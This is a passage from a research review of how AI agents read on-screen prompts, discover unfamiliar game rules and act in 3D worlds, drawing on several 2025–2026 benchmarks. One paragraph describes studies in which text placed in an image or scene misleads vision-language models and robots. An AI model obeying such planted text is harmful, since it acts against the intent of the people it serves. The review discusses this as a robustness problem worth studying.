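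Finally, the agent has to check what its action did. In one game in *Reason to Play* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 was given a text list of coloured objects and no rules. To find out which object it controlled, it chose "up". The dark blue object moved up one square, so the model identified it as its character. In The Gunk, the agent should see the gunk shrink. If it doesn't, the agent may have let go too early, aimed at the wrong spot or pressed the wrong button.

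Checking matters because it lets the agent try again after a failure. If an agent gets each of the first four steps right 90% of the time, it uses the tool correctly in about 66% of attempts ($0.9^4$). If it also recognises its failures and tries once more, its success rate rises to about 88%, assuming the two attempts are independent. They often won't be, because an agent that misreads a prompt once is likely to misread it again.

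Many games show a prompt only the first few times, so the player also has to remember it. Cradle, an agent that Tan and colleagues built on GPT-4o, saves what it learns from prompts as code. When Red Dead Redemption 2 displays instructions for an action, the model writes a short piece of code that presses the right keys, which Cradle stores and reuses when a later task needs it. SIMA 2 has no such library and only a short memory, so it may need to see the prompt again or work out the control afresh.

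The Gunk episode shows that SIMA 2 can complete all five steps at least once in a game it hasn't trained on. It doesn't show how reliably the agent does so, because the SIMA 2 paper reports no success rate for this game. The person giving the instructions could also have helped a lot, for example by waiting until the agent stood in the right place or by rewording a request that hadn't worked. And the agent's written reasoning about the cue, like its note about the red house, may have accompanied the action without causing it.

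### Unfamiliar menus in ASKA

Menus make some of these steps easier. The label is usually on the item the player has to click, and the control is nearly always a mouse click, so the agent mostly needs to be able to read. In ASKA, SIMA 2 used the text in menus it had never seen to pick the right buttons.

It had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu, however, which differs a lot from those in the training games, and learned to use it only after practising in ASKA. The SIMA 2 researchers don't explain why it struggled at first. The cause may be that the labels in a crafting menu name the items but not the procedure. A player who sees the word "campfire" knows where to click, but not which materials to collect first or how to place the finished object. If so, SIMA 2 does well when a cue shows the next action and worse when it has to infer a sequence.

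### Cue, convention or memory?

Three things could explain why SIMA 2 held down the left mouse button. It may have read the on-screen cue. It may have followed a convention, since in many games holding the left button keeps a tool running. Space Engineers, one of its training games, has a drill, a grinder and a welder, which are similar to a suction tool. Or Gemini may have already known how to play The Gunk, which came out in 2021, early enough for guides and videos to be in the model's pretraining data.

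Game interfaces have a lot in common. *Game2World Engine* (2026) sorted the interface elements in screenshots from more than 500 games into 20 named types, such as maps, health displays and inventories, plus one category for everything else. An agent trained on ten games has probably seen most of these types. However, the types only describe what the elements are for, not which buttons go with them.

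People depend heavily on such conventions. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by altering a small 2D game. The player had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink enemy, fetch a key and take it to a door. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. A different group of 120 people played each version.

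| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 2.4 times |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Appearances are misleading (spikes look like ice cream, the key looks like spikes) | 6.1 minutes | 3.4 times |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 4.2 times |
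| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 4.3 times |
| All of these clues are missing | 20 minutes | 11 times |
| Ladders look normal but need a different series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 2 times |
| Arrow keys are reversed | About 3 minutes | About 1.7 times |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so players had been using the pictures to work out what to do and in which order. The 20-minute figure may be too low, because many players gave up on the plain-block version before finishing it, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others going.

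The altered ladder is the closest to an unfamiliar mechanic. Players had to press up and then alternate between left and right, and nothing on the screen showed this. The change doubled the time they took, but removing the meaning of the objects slowed them down more. This may be because a person who recognises a ladder knows it is for climbing and keeps trying keys until something works. An agent that recognises a tool could also use its knowledge of what the tool is for and keep trying actions until one works.

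Players took longer with misleading appearances than with plain blocks, which suggests that false clues hinder players more than having no clues. Convention can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 players went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

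Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent, on a simpler game because the main one was too hard for it. The agent had no prior knowledge to lose, and hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or disguising empty space did not significantly change how fast it learned. It needed nearly twice as many interactions when platforms no longer looked alike, probably because its image network treats things that look alike as the same. An agent built on Gemini should resemble the human players more, since it starts with a lot of knowledge about keys, doors and ladders.

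### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could apply the same method to the suction tool. The table shows whether an agent would succeed on its first attempt if it relied entirely on the cue, on convention or on memory of the game.

| Version of the game | Cue | Convention | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cue is missing | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cue says to tap E, but only holding the left mouse button works | No | Yes | Yes |
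| The tool now needs the G key, and the cue says so | Yes | No | No |
| A newly made game has a similar tool, with the usual control and no cue | No | Yes | No |

A real agent will probably rely partly on the cue and partly on other information, so the size of each change in its success rate matters. If removing the cue lowered success from 80% to 50%, the agent would be using the cue but often managing without it. About 40 attempts with the cue and 40 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with other tools, because results from one suction tool are weak evidence about mechanics in general.

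Rewording the cue, for example to DRAW IN and KEEP PRESSED, would show whether the agent understands the words or only recognises a familiar prompt. The researchers could also rename the game and its objects to make remembered game guides less useful, though a model may still recognise what it is playing. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways, including as a story, and counted how often models named the original game in their reasoning. Models could play well without naming it, but the paper notes that they may have recognised it without writing this down.

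Erasing a cue with an editing program can leave a smudge that may confuse the agent, so a fair comparison would also erase something irrelevant of the same size. *GameScrub* (2026) presents a method for removing interface elements from gameplay video, including prompts that appear only briefly. Two of the older methods it was compared with left some elements in place, and another left visible patches in most clips. But these methods edit recordings, whereas an agent needs a live picture that responds to its actions. Removing the cue by changing the game's files would be better where the developer allows it.

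No published study appears to have run this experiment in a 3D game. *CogArena* (2026) ran a cruder test on online versions of psychology experiments, removing the screenshots and leaving agents only the page's text. Scores fell by 31% to 53% on all four tasks, though only three of the drops were statistically significant. Scores fell even on tasks whose content was entirely text, apparently because the agents had been using the screenshots to navigate the page. Removing the whole picture therefore removes more than the cue, so the experiment needs to change only the words.

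The prompt could also change the result. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) altered images to see whether models' actions depended on them. With one prompt, the model MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose its most common action 98% of the time. When the prompt asked it to reason first, this fell to 49%. Researchers who used only the first prompt might wrongly conclude that the model can't use what it sees.

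### Reading rules that change every time

Researchers have run more controlled tests in small grid worlds, where they can change the rules. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game, Read to Fight Monsters, in which the rules change every episode and a short document describes them.

In one episode, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. According to the document, goblins belong to this group, and "fanatical" and "shimmering" weapons beat fire monsters. The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and a weapon that works only on the bat. The agent has to pick up the sword and attack the goblin. If it picks up the wrong weapon or fights the bat, it loses. Memorising these rules does not help, because in the next episode goblins may belong to another group and fanatical weapons may beat something else.

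The test episodes used combinations of monsters, groups and weapons that never appeared in training. In the simplest version, where the monsters stood still, the agent won 83% of test episodes on a 6 by 6 grid and 66% on a 10 by 10 grid. Weaker versions of the agent won about half of the 6 by 6 episodes, because they often picked up a weapon at random and then attacked the right monster. The full agent's 83% win rate is therefore good evidence that it used the document to choose its weapon.

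The complete game added moving monsters, larger groups and more varied wording. The agent won 43% to 55% of test episodes, depending on the grid sizes used for training and testing, whereas people could win consistently. Some agents lost because they spent the whole episode running away from monsters, not because they misread. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 27 percentage points. Training had to start with the simple version and add one difficulty at a time. An agent that began with the complete game on the small grid won only 23% of its training episodes.

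Zhong and colleagues' agent received the contents of each square as words, so it could match "goblin" in the document with "goblin" on the grid. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this help in a game called Messenger. The agent has to collect a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. A manual explains each character's role, and two games can look identical but differ in these roles. The characters appear on the 10 by 10 grid as symbols with no names, so the agent has to learn from rewards alone that "crook" and "thief" refer to the same symbol.

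The researchers collected 5,316 descriptions from online workers and reserved some for the tests. They also made sure that no character that carried the message or was the goal in a test game had that same role in training. The table shows the percentage of games won. For the agent in the second row, the researchers specified which description belonged to which character.

| | Characters stand still | Characters move | Some characters look the same but move differently |
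|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that had to match descriptions itself | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Agent that received the correct matches | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Expert human players | 98% | 98% | 84% |

In the hardest version, the manual might say that the fleeing mage is the goal and the chasing mage is an enemy. The agent given the correct matches won 80% of these games, so the others were losing mainly because they couldn't connect the text with the right character. An agent in The Gunk faces the same step when it has to decide what ABSORB applies to. The agent that had to make its own matches also won only 22% of the hardest training games, so it had not learned the task properly even in training.

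Hanjie and colleagues then altered the manual for games with moving characters, an experiment similar to the one proposed for the suction tool. The win rate fell from 85% to 78% when they added a description of an absent character, to 75% when they used unfamiliar synonyms, and to 33% when they deleted one description. A person could often have worked out the missing role by elimination, because there were only three characters and three roles, and the manual still described the other two. The agent apparently relied on the descriptions it had without inferring the missing one. The researchers didn't test false descriptions.

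These agents could learn to read because their training required it. The same symbol could be an enemy in one game and the goal in the next, so a fixed habit would fail. Habits rarely fail this way in commercial games. The closest equivalent is the scrambled keys in Game-TARS's training, but the agent finds the new keys in its prompt, not on the screen. The grid worlds were also much easier to see and act in. The agents received the rules as plain text, although some sentences were irrelevant. They chose from a few moves and never had to hold a button down.

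Robots that operate household appliances have a similar problem, because the function of a button or handle is often unclear from its appearance. *CheckManual* (2025) tests robots on simulated appliances that come with manuals. *RealAppliance* (2025) argues that a model's common sense rarely matches the details of a particular appliance. In *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025), the ApBot system averaged 90% success with a real blender, water dispenser and induction cooker. A language model that chose actions directly, with the help of an image, averaged 83%. ApBot did better with the cooker (100% against 50%) and worse with the water dispenser (70% against 100%), so this small test doesn't settle which approach is better. *RealAppliance* also objects that ApBot's tests on simulated appliances assume the robot knows the appliance's exact state after every action,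 so it doesn't have to check the effect by looking.

### How well do models read game interfaces?

Several recent game tests can't show how an agent uses on-screen cues, because they supply the controls in words and a model can do well without learning any from the screen. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang and Griffiths, 2025) gives models the raw screen and a description of the objectives and controls. *PlaySuite* tells models to prefer the keys named in its instructions.

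*StarBench* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models in eight battles in Honkai: Star Rail. In one condition, the model received only a screenshot and had to act by clicking exact coordinates and pressing keys. In the other condition, software converted small on-screen details, such as health percentages and the names of status effects, into text for the model. The software also located the enemies, and the model could choose a character, a move and a target without finding them on the screen.

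The models had considerable trouble turning what they saw into correct actions when they had only the screenshot. But the software that helped them changed both how they read the screen and how they clicked, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the trouble came from reading. A third condition, with the written details but no help with clicking, would separate the two. Newer models may also do better than those of 2025.

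This game conveys much of what a player needs to know through visual cues rather than text. A character's portrait glows when a special attack is ready, and the skill button becomes unavailable when the team has no skill points left. A model could read all the text correctly and still miss both cues. The developers also keep changing the game's interface, enemies and balance, so old knowledge becomes less reliable and an agent needs to rely more on the current screen.

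On-screen text can also mislead an agent. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) found that vision-language models sometimes answer according to text overlaid on a video even when the video contradicts it. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) found that printed text could lead a robot in a simulated home to pick up and carry the wrong object. An agent in a game might likewise mistake a sign or another player's message for a prompt. It could recover by checking whether its action had worked, since a wrong key press usually does little harm in a game.

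## How do agents cope when the rules themselves are new?

On-screen cues cover only some of a game's rules. In an unfamiliar game, players and agents usually have to discover the others, such as which surfaces give way or which materials combine. To test whether agents can do this, researchers need games whose rules a model can't have read about, and several groups built such games in 2026. In *OmniGameArena*, Lin and colleagues made mostly 3D worlds that agents see as images. Others used text or simple grids, which give clearer evidence on whether a model can infer a new rule.

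### Twelve games built for the test

The games in *OmniGameArena* run on Unreal Engine 5. Seven are for one player, three are contests between two agents, and two require a pair of agents to cooperate. Before release, Lin and colleagues searched the web for the games' names, task phrases and rule descriptions to make sure none already appeared there. Some of the scenery comes from an online marketplace, so individual objects may be familiar to agents, but the levels, scripts and scoring are new.

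In a screenshot test, a model recognised none of these games but described the mechanics of half of them. In three older collections, BALROG, LMGame-Bench and ORAK, it described the mechanics of every game. It recognised 66.7% of the games in BALROG and all of those in the other two.

The model probably worked out the rules in that half of the games from the pictures, since a raised track with gaps and a finish line looks like an obstacle course to anyone who has seen one. Lin and colleagues attribute that half to leakage of remembered rules, but a model can't remember the rules of a game that didn't exist during its training. About half of these games therefore seem to have mechanics that are easy to guess, and a good score in one of those is weak evidence that an agent can cope with a new rule.

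The table shows first-attempt scores in the one-player games. Open-P2P, like NitroGen, is a policy trained on recorded play, and the other agents are general vision-language models.

| Game | Aim | Highest score | NitroGen | Open-P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObstacleRun2D | Reach the end of a side-scrolling course | GPT-5.5, 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ObstacleRun3D | Reach the end of a 3D obstacle course | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
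| LastStand | Stay on a platform as its tiles fall away | GPT-5.5, 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| MonsterShoot | Find and shoot monsters | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| SceneEscape | Complete tasks set by characters in order to escape | GPT-5.5, 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CueChase | Find and activate hidden triggers | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| SoloCraft | Collect, prepare and deliver items | GPT-5.5, 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

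A score is the share of the possible distance, survival time, damage, tasks or deliveries. GPT-5.5's score of 0.47 in ObstacleRun2D means that it covered 47% of the course on average, not that it finished 47% of the time.

Each figure averages only five episodes. GPT-5.5's scores in LastStand have a standard deviation of 0.26, which gives its average a standard error of about 0.11, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.31, could easily be chance. Gemini's lead in MonsterShoot is probably real, because the gap to second place is more than three times its standard error. The paper's text lists SceneEscape as a game in which the older GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.5, but its table gives GPT-5.5 the higher score (0.72 against 0.68).

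These scores are also from June 2026, before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released. No scores for newer models seem to be public.

NitroGen and Open-P2P scored 0.12 or less in every game. That is poor for policies trained on so much play, but the comparison with the general models is uneven. NitroGen takes neither instructions nor earlier frames as input, so nobody could tell it to fill an order in SoloCraft, and it had no record of what its last action did. Both policies also ran in real time, whereas the game paused for the general models. Lin and colleagues did not test an agent that combines a pretrained model with training on play, such as SIMA 2, so the low scores don't show that practice in other games is useless in a new one.

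The general models also received system instructions. The paper does not reproduce them, so it is unclear how many of the rules the models had to discover.

### The cost of thinking

GPT-5.5 needs about 16 seconds of computation per decision in one of the two-player games, 80 times as long as Lumine has for a step. For the scores above, Lin and colleagues paused the game during each decision. To account for computation time, they then reran some of the games. The game still paused while the model computed, but it then ran for the same length of time before the action took effect. This required reliable timings from the provider, which were available for four models.

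GPT-5.5's score in MonsterShoot fell from 0.46 to 0.06, as one would expect when the target has moved before the shot. Its score in SoloCraft fell from 0.25 to 0.05 because it took far fewer actions, about 8 per episode instead of 43. The actions it did take were still useful, since its score per action hardly changed (0.0059 before and 0.0065 after).

In LastStand, the delay may even have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0.25 with it, up from 0.15. Lin and colleagues suggest that a player who rarely moves has fewer chances to step into a hole. Each score comes from five episodes, so chance could also explain the rise.

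### When the tiles began to fall in groups

LastStand was the most direct test of a changed mechanic. The character stands on a tiled platform high in the air. Tiles turn red as a warning and then fall one at a time. The score is the share of the time limit that the character survives.

Four models played ten rounds of five episodes after their first attempt. Between rounds, each model reviewed recordings of its own play, listed what had gone wrong and wrote itself up to 1,200 tokens of advice. A separate language model rejected any advice that contained memorised details of the map. The advice went into the prompt for the next round, and the models' weights did not change. If a round's score fell below half of the best so far, the model went back to its best advice and revised that.

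In their best rounds, the models survived for 79% to 96% of the time limit, compared with 15% to 42% without advice. Picking the best of ten noisy rounds exaggerates the gain somewhat. By the last round, the two Claude Opus models had lost 40% to 52% of their peak scores, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini had kept almost all of theirs.

Lin and colleagues then tested each model's best advice in three altered versions of the game. The table shows how much the advice changed the model's score in each version.

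| Model | Original game | Same rules, new random seed | Connected groups of tiles fall together | Falling tiles follow the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +437% | +175% | −72% | +6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +201% | −45% | −76% | −21% |
| GPT-5.5 | +130% | +57% | +79% | +6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +305% | +166% | −36% | +12% |

When tiles fell in groups, Opus 4.7's advice cut its score from about 0.35 to 0.08, while GPT-5.5's advice raised its score from about 0.53 to 0.96.

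The wording of the advice suggests why. Opus 4.6 had written to itself, "Your default action is absolute stillness". Its advice was to ignore nearby red tiles, move only when its own tile turned red, and then take one or two small steps. This works when tiles fall one at a time, because a small step usually reaches an intact tile. When a connected group falls, the neighbouring tiles are red too. A character that has waited for its own tile to turn red may then have no intact tile within reach, and one small step takes it onto another tile that is about to fall. Gemini's advice was similar. Opus 4.7's was shorter and warned against repeated forward steps and jumps, but it didn't mention leaving a red tile.

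GPT-5.5's advice to itself also included holding still on a safe tile, but it added moving in short bursts, pausing after each to look again, and ending each move near the middle of the largest connected patch of intact tiles. None of this depends on how many tiles fall at once, since it relies on checking which tiles are safe now. If half the patch turns red, the character sets off towards the other half and corrects its course after each burst. Opus 4.6's advice relied instead on the next tile usually being safe, which was true of the original game.

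This explanation fits the texts, but Opus 4.7's result is harder to interpret. Its advice cut its score by 45% in the version where only the random seed had changed, so it may have been poor advice that happened to work in one round. GPT-5.5 already had the highest score in the grouped version before it received any advice, so it may just be better at getting to safety. Giving each model the other's advice would show how much the wording matters, but Lin and colleagues report no such test.

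None of the advice helped much when the falling tiles followed the player. Any spot where the character settles soon becomes dangerous, so advice to stay on a safe tile no longer works, even with GPT-5.5's tendency to look again.

The advice remained much more useful when the rules stayed the same. In SharedFloor, two copies of a model fill orders together in a workshop. The altered versions moved the workbenches and items, and every model's advice raised its score in every version, by 6% to 56%. The advice was mostly about dividing the work, such as checking what the partner is carrying before choosing an order, which is useful wherever the workbenches are.

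ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar mistake by two of the same models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games on a grid, in which players must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. A model could win the first level while misunderstanding a mechanic, then confidently base its plan for the second level on that misunderstanding. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong rule, while GPT-5.5 failed to settle on any compact rule. Failing to settle is usually a weakness, but in LastStand it may have helped GPT-5.5 by keeping its advice from depending on one pattern of falling tiles, though this is speculation.

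### Hidden rules in a line of text

When a model falls in LastStand, it may have misunderstood the rule, misjudged which tile was red or stepped too far. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the demands on vision and movement. Its 70 games appear as short strings of text, usually a single line, and each action is a single character. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning a level.

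In one game, lilies grow only where roses have died. In another, the player has already learned to turn the letter n into a bridge, but the bridge is too short for the next level's barrier, which is three characters wide. Many of the games have a practice mode in which steps don't count towards the level's limit. By experimenting there, the player can find that standing on a ~ symbol makes the bridge three times as long. The player then has to return to the real level, carry the ~ to the barrier and build the bridge from there.

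Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, won 50 of the 70 games (71.4%), but only 40% of those in the two hardest of the seven tiers. At least one person solved each game on a first attempt, so the games can be solved without practice. This is not a human success rate, since different people may have solved different games, and some of the players came from puzzle-solving communities. If a game is likewise counted as won when at least one model won it, the models won 57 of the 70.

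Battleday and colleagues also tested whether the games were hard because the rules were unknown. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 with a short description of them, which contained no strategies or sequences of moves. Gemini could therefore plan and act well enough to win almost every game, and its main problem was finding out the rules.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) guessed in August that models would match people on *DiG-bench* by the middle of 2027. Progress already looks faster than that, at least on the 21 public games. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, won an average of 18 of them at its highest reasoning effort, with no special tools.

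### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, raised that figure further by changing how the model keeps track of what it has learned. Schema is a harness, meaning the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. It has the model write its current theory of the game as a program $P$, which predicts what the next action will do:

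$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ the action, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ the predicted next observation, and $z_t$ whatever the program needs to remember, such as an item the player picked up earlier. The harness replays every action taken so far and lists the cases the program predicts wrongly. The model revises the program until its predictions match the recorded results. The model can then use the program to search for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal or test a doubtful rule, without using up moves in the game. When the model acts, the harness compares each result with the prediction and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

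In one game, the player has to find out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. After the game accepted "a", GPT-6 Astra guessed that strings had to end in a. The game then rejected "ba", so the model guessed that they had to start and end in a. The game ruled that out too by accepting "ac". The model next guessed that a string needs more a's than b's. It tested this on "baa", "abba" and "cad", got the predicted answer each time, and then classified all eight strings in the quiz correctly.

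The table shows how many of the 21 public games GPT-6 Astra won on average over three runs.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema helped most when the model reasoned less on its own. Zeng and colleagues say that Schema solves all the public games, which is true of one run at maximum effort. Across all effort levels and runs, the model with Schema won 161 of 162 attempts at games in the first six tiers but only 17 of 27 in the hardest tier, where it won 5 of 27 with the basic harness. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends in April, months before the games came out, so the model is unlikely to have known them. But anyone developing a harness can study the public games, so the 49 private ones would be a stronger test.

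Stopping a plan at the first mismatch matters a lot when a rule differs from what the agent assumed. Zeng and colleagues removed this check and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest ARC-AGI-3 games. Its score, which rewards solving levels in few actions, fell from 72.9% to 52.4%. In one game, the agent believed it could reuse a refuelling station. The station vanished on the first step of a 43-action plan, but the agent carried out the other 42 steps, returned to the empty spot and ran out of energy. Keeping the agent's theory of the game in prose instead of a program also lowered the score, to 58.8%.

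The advice in LastStand had neither safeguard. It was fixed text, and nothing compared its assumptions with what the tiles were doing. If a program had predicted that tiles would fall one at a time, its prediction would have been wrong as soon as a group fell, and the error would have shown the agent that it needed a new theory.

Keeping the full record of what happened may also protect an agent from its own wrong conclusions. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 text games whose rules defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. In another, the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, Claude Opus 5, using a method that rewrites the prompt between episodes, added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

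Li and colleagues compared six memory methods and conclude that complete histories can be better than summaries, though the evidence is mixed. With the model Kimi K3, keeping complete histories gave the highest peak scores, but with Opus 5, two of the methods that summarise experience did better.

In the same study, the top human players reached a higher peak score than the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 (84.3 points against 80.1), but the agent had a higher average over all its episodes (61.0 against 53.5). The researchers picked the top players by their peak scores, which favours people on that measure, so the comparison does not establish that people learn unfamiliar rules better.

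### Wrong theory, bad eyesight or a clumsy step?

Giving an agent the rules, as Battleday and colleagues did, is a good way to find out why it fails. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Witness* and also varied what the model saw. In their puzzles, the player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. Scores reflect how few actions an agent needs compared with people, up to a maximum of 100.

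Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6 with some general guidance and 97.8 when it was given the rules, so nearly all of its difficulty was in discovering them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 9.1 with the guidance and 10.1 with the rules. Even when it was given the rules, it couldn't turn them into valid paths.

Ning and colleagues then replaced a text drawing of the board with the raw grid of 64 by 64 pixels. On a harder set of games, Opus 5's score hardly changed (from 30.6 to 30.3), but its predecessor Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, and Kimi K3 fell from 24.6 to 8.7. The rules were the same in both conditions, so the raw-grid scores alone might make Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 look much worse at inferring rules than they are.

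*DiG-bench* includes a similar comparison, for which Battleday and colleagues rewrote five of ARC-AGI-3's visual games as strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every level of the text versions in about as many steps as people took, but it scores 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 itself. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from seeing the grid and reasoning about space. But the researchers could not carry over all of the spatial logic, so some text versions may also have been easier puzzles.

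Newer models do far better on the original visual versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with an adapter supplied by OpenAI. GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 0.4%. Low scores from spring 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can infer.

These are still flat, turn-based grids. MazeBench is closer to a 3D game. It has 256 connected rooms with lifts, bridges, springs and ice, and the player has to discover how they work. In a single 36-hour run with Schema, GPT-6 Astra collected 33 of the 100 gems. The same model in OpenAI's coding tool Codex collected 23, and the median for the 50 best human players on the leaderboard was 29. The agent learned in one room that a character on ice slides until something blocks it or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 actions later,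 it used that rule to plan a 38-step route through an ice maze it had never seen, and every step went as predicted.

This is strong evidence that a model can discover a mechanic in a 3D world and apply it in a new place. But the agent read each room as text characters and moved in discrete steps, with an undo command. It never had to recognise ice in an image, aim at anything or react in time. Schema would also be much harder to use in a game like The Gunk, because Schema's program would have to predict images unless the agent first turned each image into a reliable list of objects.

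Clumsy control also makes the rules themselves harder to learn. Suppose an agent suspects that holding a button cuts down a tree. It tries, and the tree stays up. In a text game, the action is certain to have happened as intended, so one failure can rule the theory out. In a 3D game, the agent may have stood too far away or let go too early. If $p$ is its initial confidence in the theory and $q$ the chance that an attempt would succeed if the theory were true, then after $n$ independent failures its confidence should be

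$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n + 1 - p}$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 50%, one failure lowers the agent's confidence only to 33%, and four failures lower it to about 6%. An agent with poor aim therefore needs more experiments to learn the same rule, and is more likely to give up on a correct theory or keep a wrong one.

LastStand would be a good place to separate these problems in 3D. Researchers could tell Opus 4.7 that tiles now fall in groups, give it a text map of the intact tiles, or have a program carry out its steps. They could test each of these aids alone and then all three together. If the explanation alone restored its score, the model had failed to infer the new rule. If only the map helped, the model had trouble seeing, and if only the program helped, it had trouble moving.

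## Can a general model act in a 3D world without being trained to act?

The models that worked out hidden rules in text games, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, are general-purpose models. If they could also control a character using only what is on the screen, developers would not need thousands of hours of recorded play. In 2025 that ability looked far off.

### Gemini before the game training

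The SIMA 2 researchers tested two ordinary Gemini models on the automatically scored tasks in the agent's ten training environments. They worked hard on the prompts to get both models to write their actions in the right format. Gemini Flash-Lite, the model SIMA 2 was built from, completed 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. *SIMA 2* concludes that competent action does not emerge from pretraining on text and images but "must be explicitly enabled through training".

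SIMA 2 completes about 65% of tasks in its training games, so the training worked. It is less clear why the untrained models failed. They may have picked the right action but moved the mouse the wrong distance. They may also have been too slow, since commercial games don't pause and some tasks allow only three seconds. If Gemini Pro played under those limits, it would have failed many tasks because of its response time alone.

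Learning from recordings also lowered the agent's score on the AIME maths exam by a quarter. The score partly recovered after reinforcement learning, but the recovery may be noise. Each AIME paper has only 15 questions, so a score of 60% on one year's two papers has a standard error of about 9 points. A general model that could act without game training would avoid such losses.

### Three results from late 2026

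By autumn 2026, general models had achieved results that seem to contradict the 2025 conclusion. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of a Google model defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 tasks based on the crime game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), and GPT-6 Astra completed 70.9% of them. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at household and factory tasks with a simulated robot.

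The models had very different access to these worlds:

| Test | What the model perceived | How it acted | Did the world wait? | How familiar was the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemini, 2025 | Images of the screen | Keyboard and mouse | Probably not | Seven commercial games and three research environments |
| Minecraft | Text, including exact positions | Programs for a bot library | No | Very familiar from the model's training data |
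| GTAGym | Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | Yes | A rebuilt city, with tasks from a famous game |
| Humanoid robot | Images from a head camera | Code that controls the robot | Unclear | New rooms, after five practice attempts per task |

### Beating Minecraft with 2,783 programs

The Minecraft agents received no images of the game. Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs, for example to walk to some coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, ran each program. The agent then read a text report of its position, health, inventory and any errors, and wrote the next program. The team needed 2,783 programs, 27 hours and 14 minutes, and about $520. The instructions it received set the goal but contained no strategy.

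The agents died 605 times, about once every three minutes across the team, even though the game was on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage. Errors ended 22% of their programs. They spent nearly 14 hours in the dragon's realm. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on top of pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. Guides to Minecraft routinely explain this, and the model had learned a great deal about the game from its training data, so having a fact in the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it when it needs it.

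Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, which isn't enough to measure how reliable the agents are. They also mention an independent project in which one Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty using 37 ready-made tools. Success is therefore not limited to one model or to Easy difficulty.

### Why a program is easier than a mouse

To mine iron, an agent that sees only the screen has to recognise the ore, walk up to it without falling into a hole, put the crosshair on it and hold the left mouse button until the block breaks. Mineflayer removes nearly all of this work. It gives the agent the name and exact position of every nearby block, including blocks hidden behind solid rock. An add-on plans the route, and a single command digs the block.

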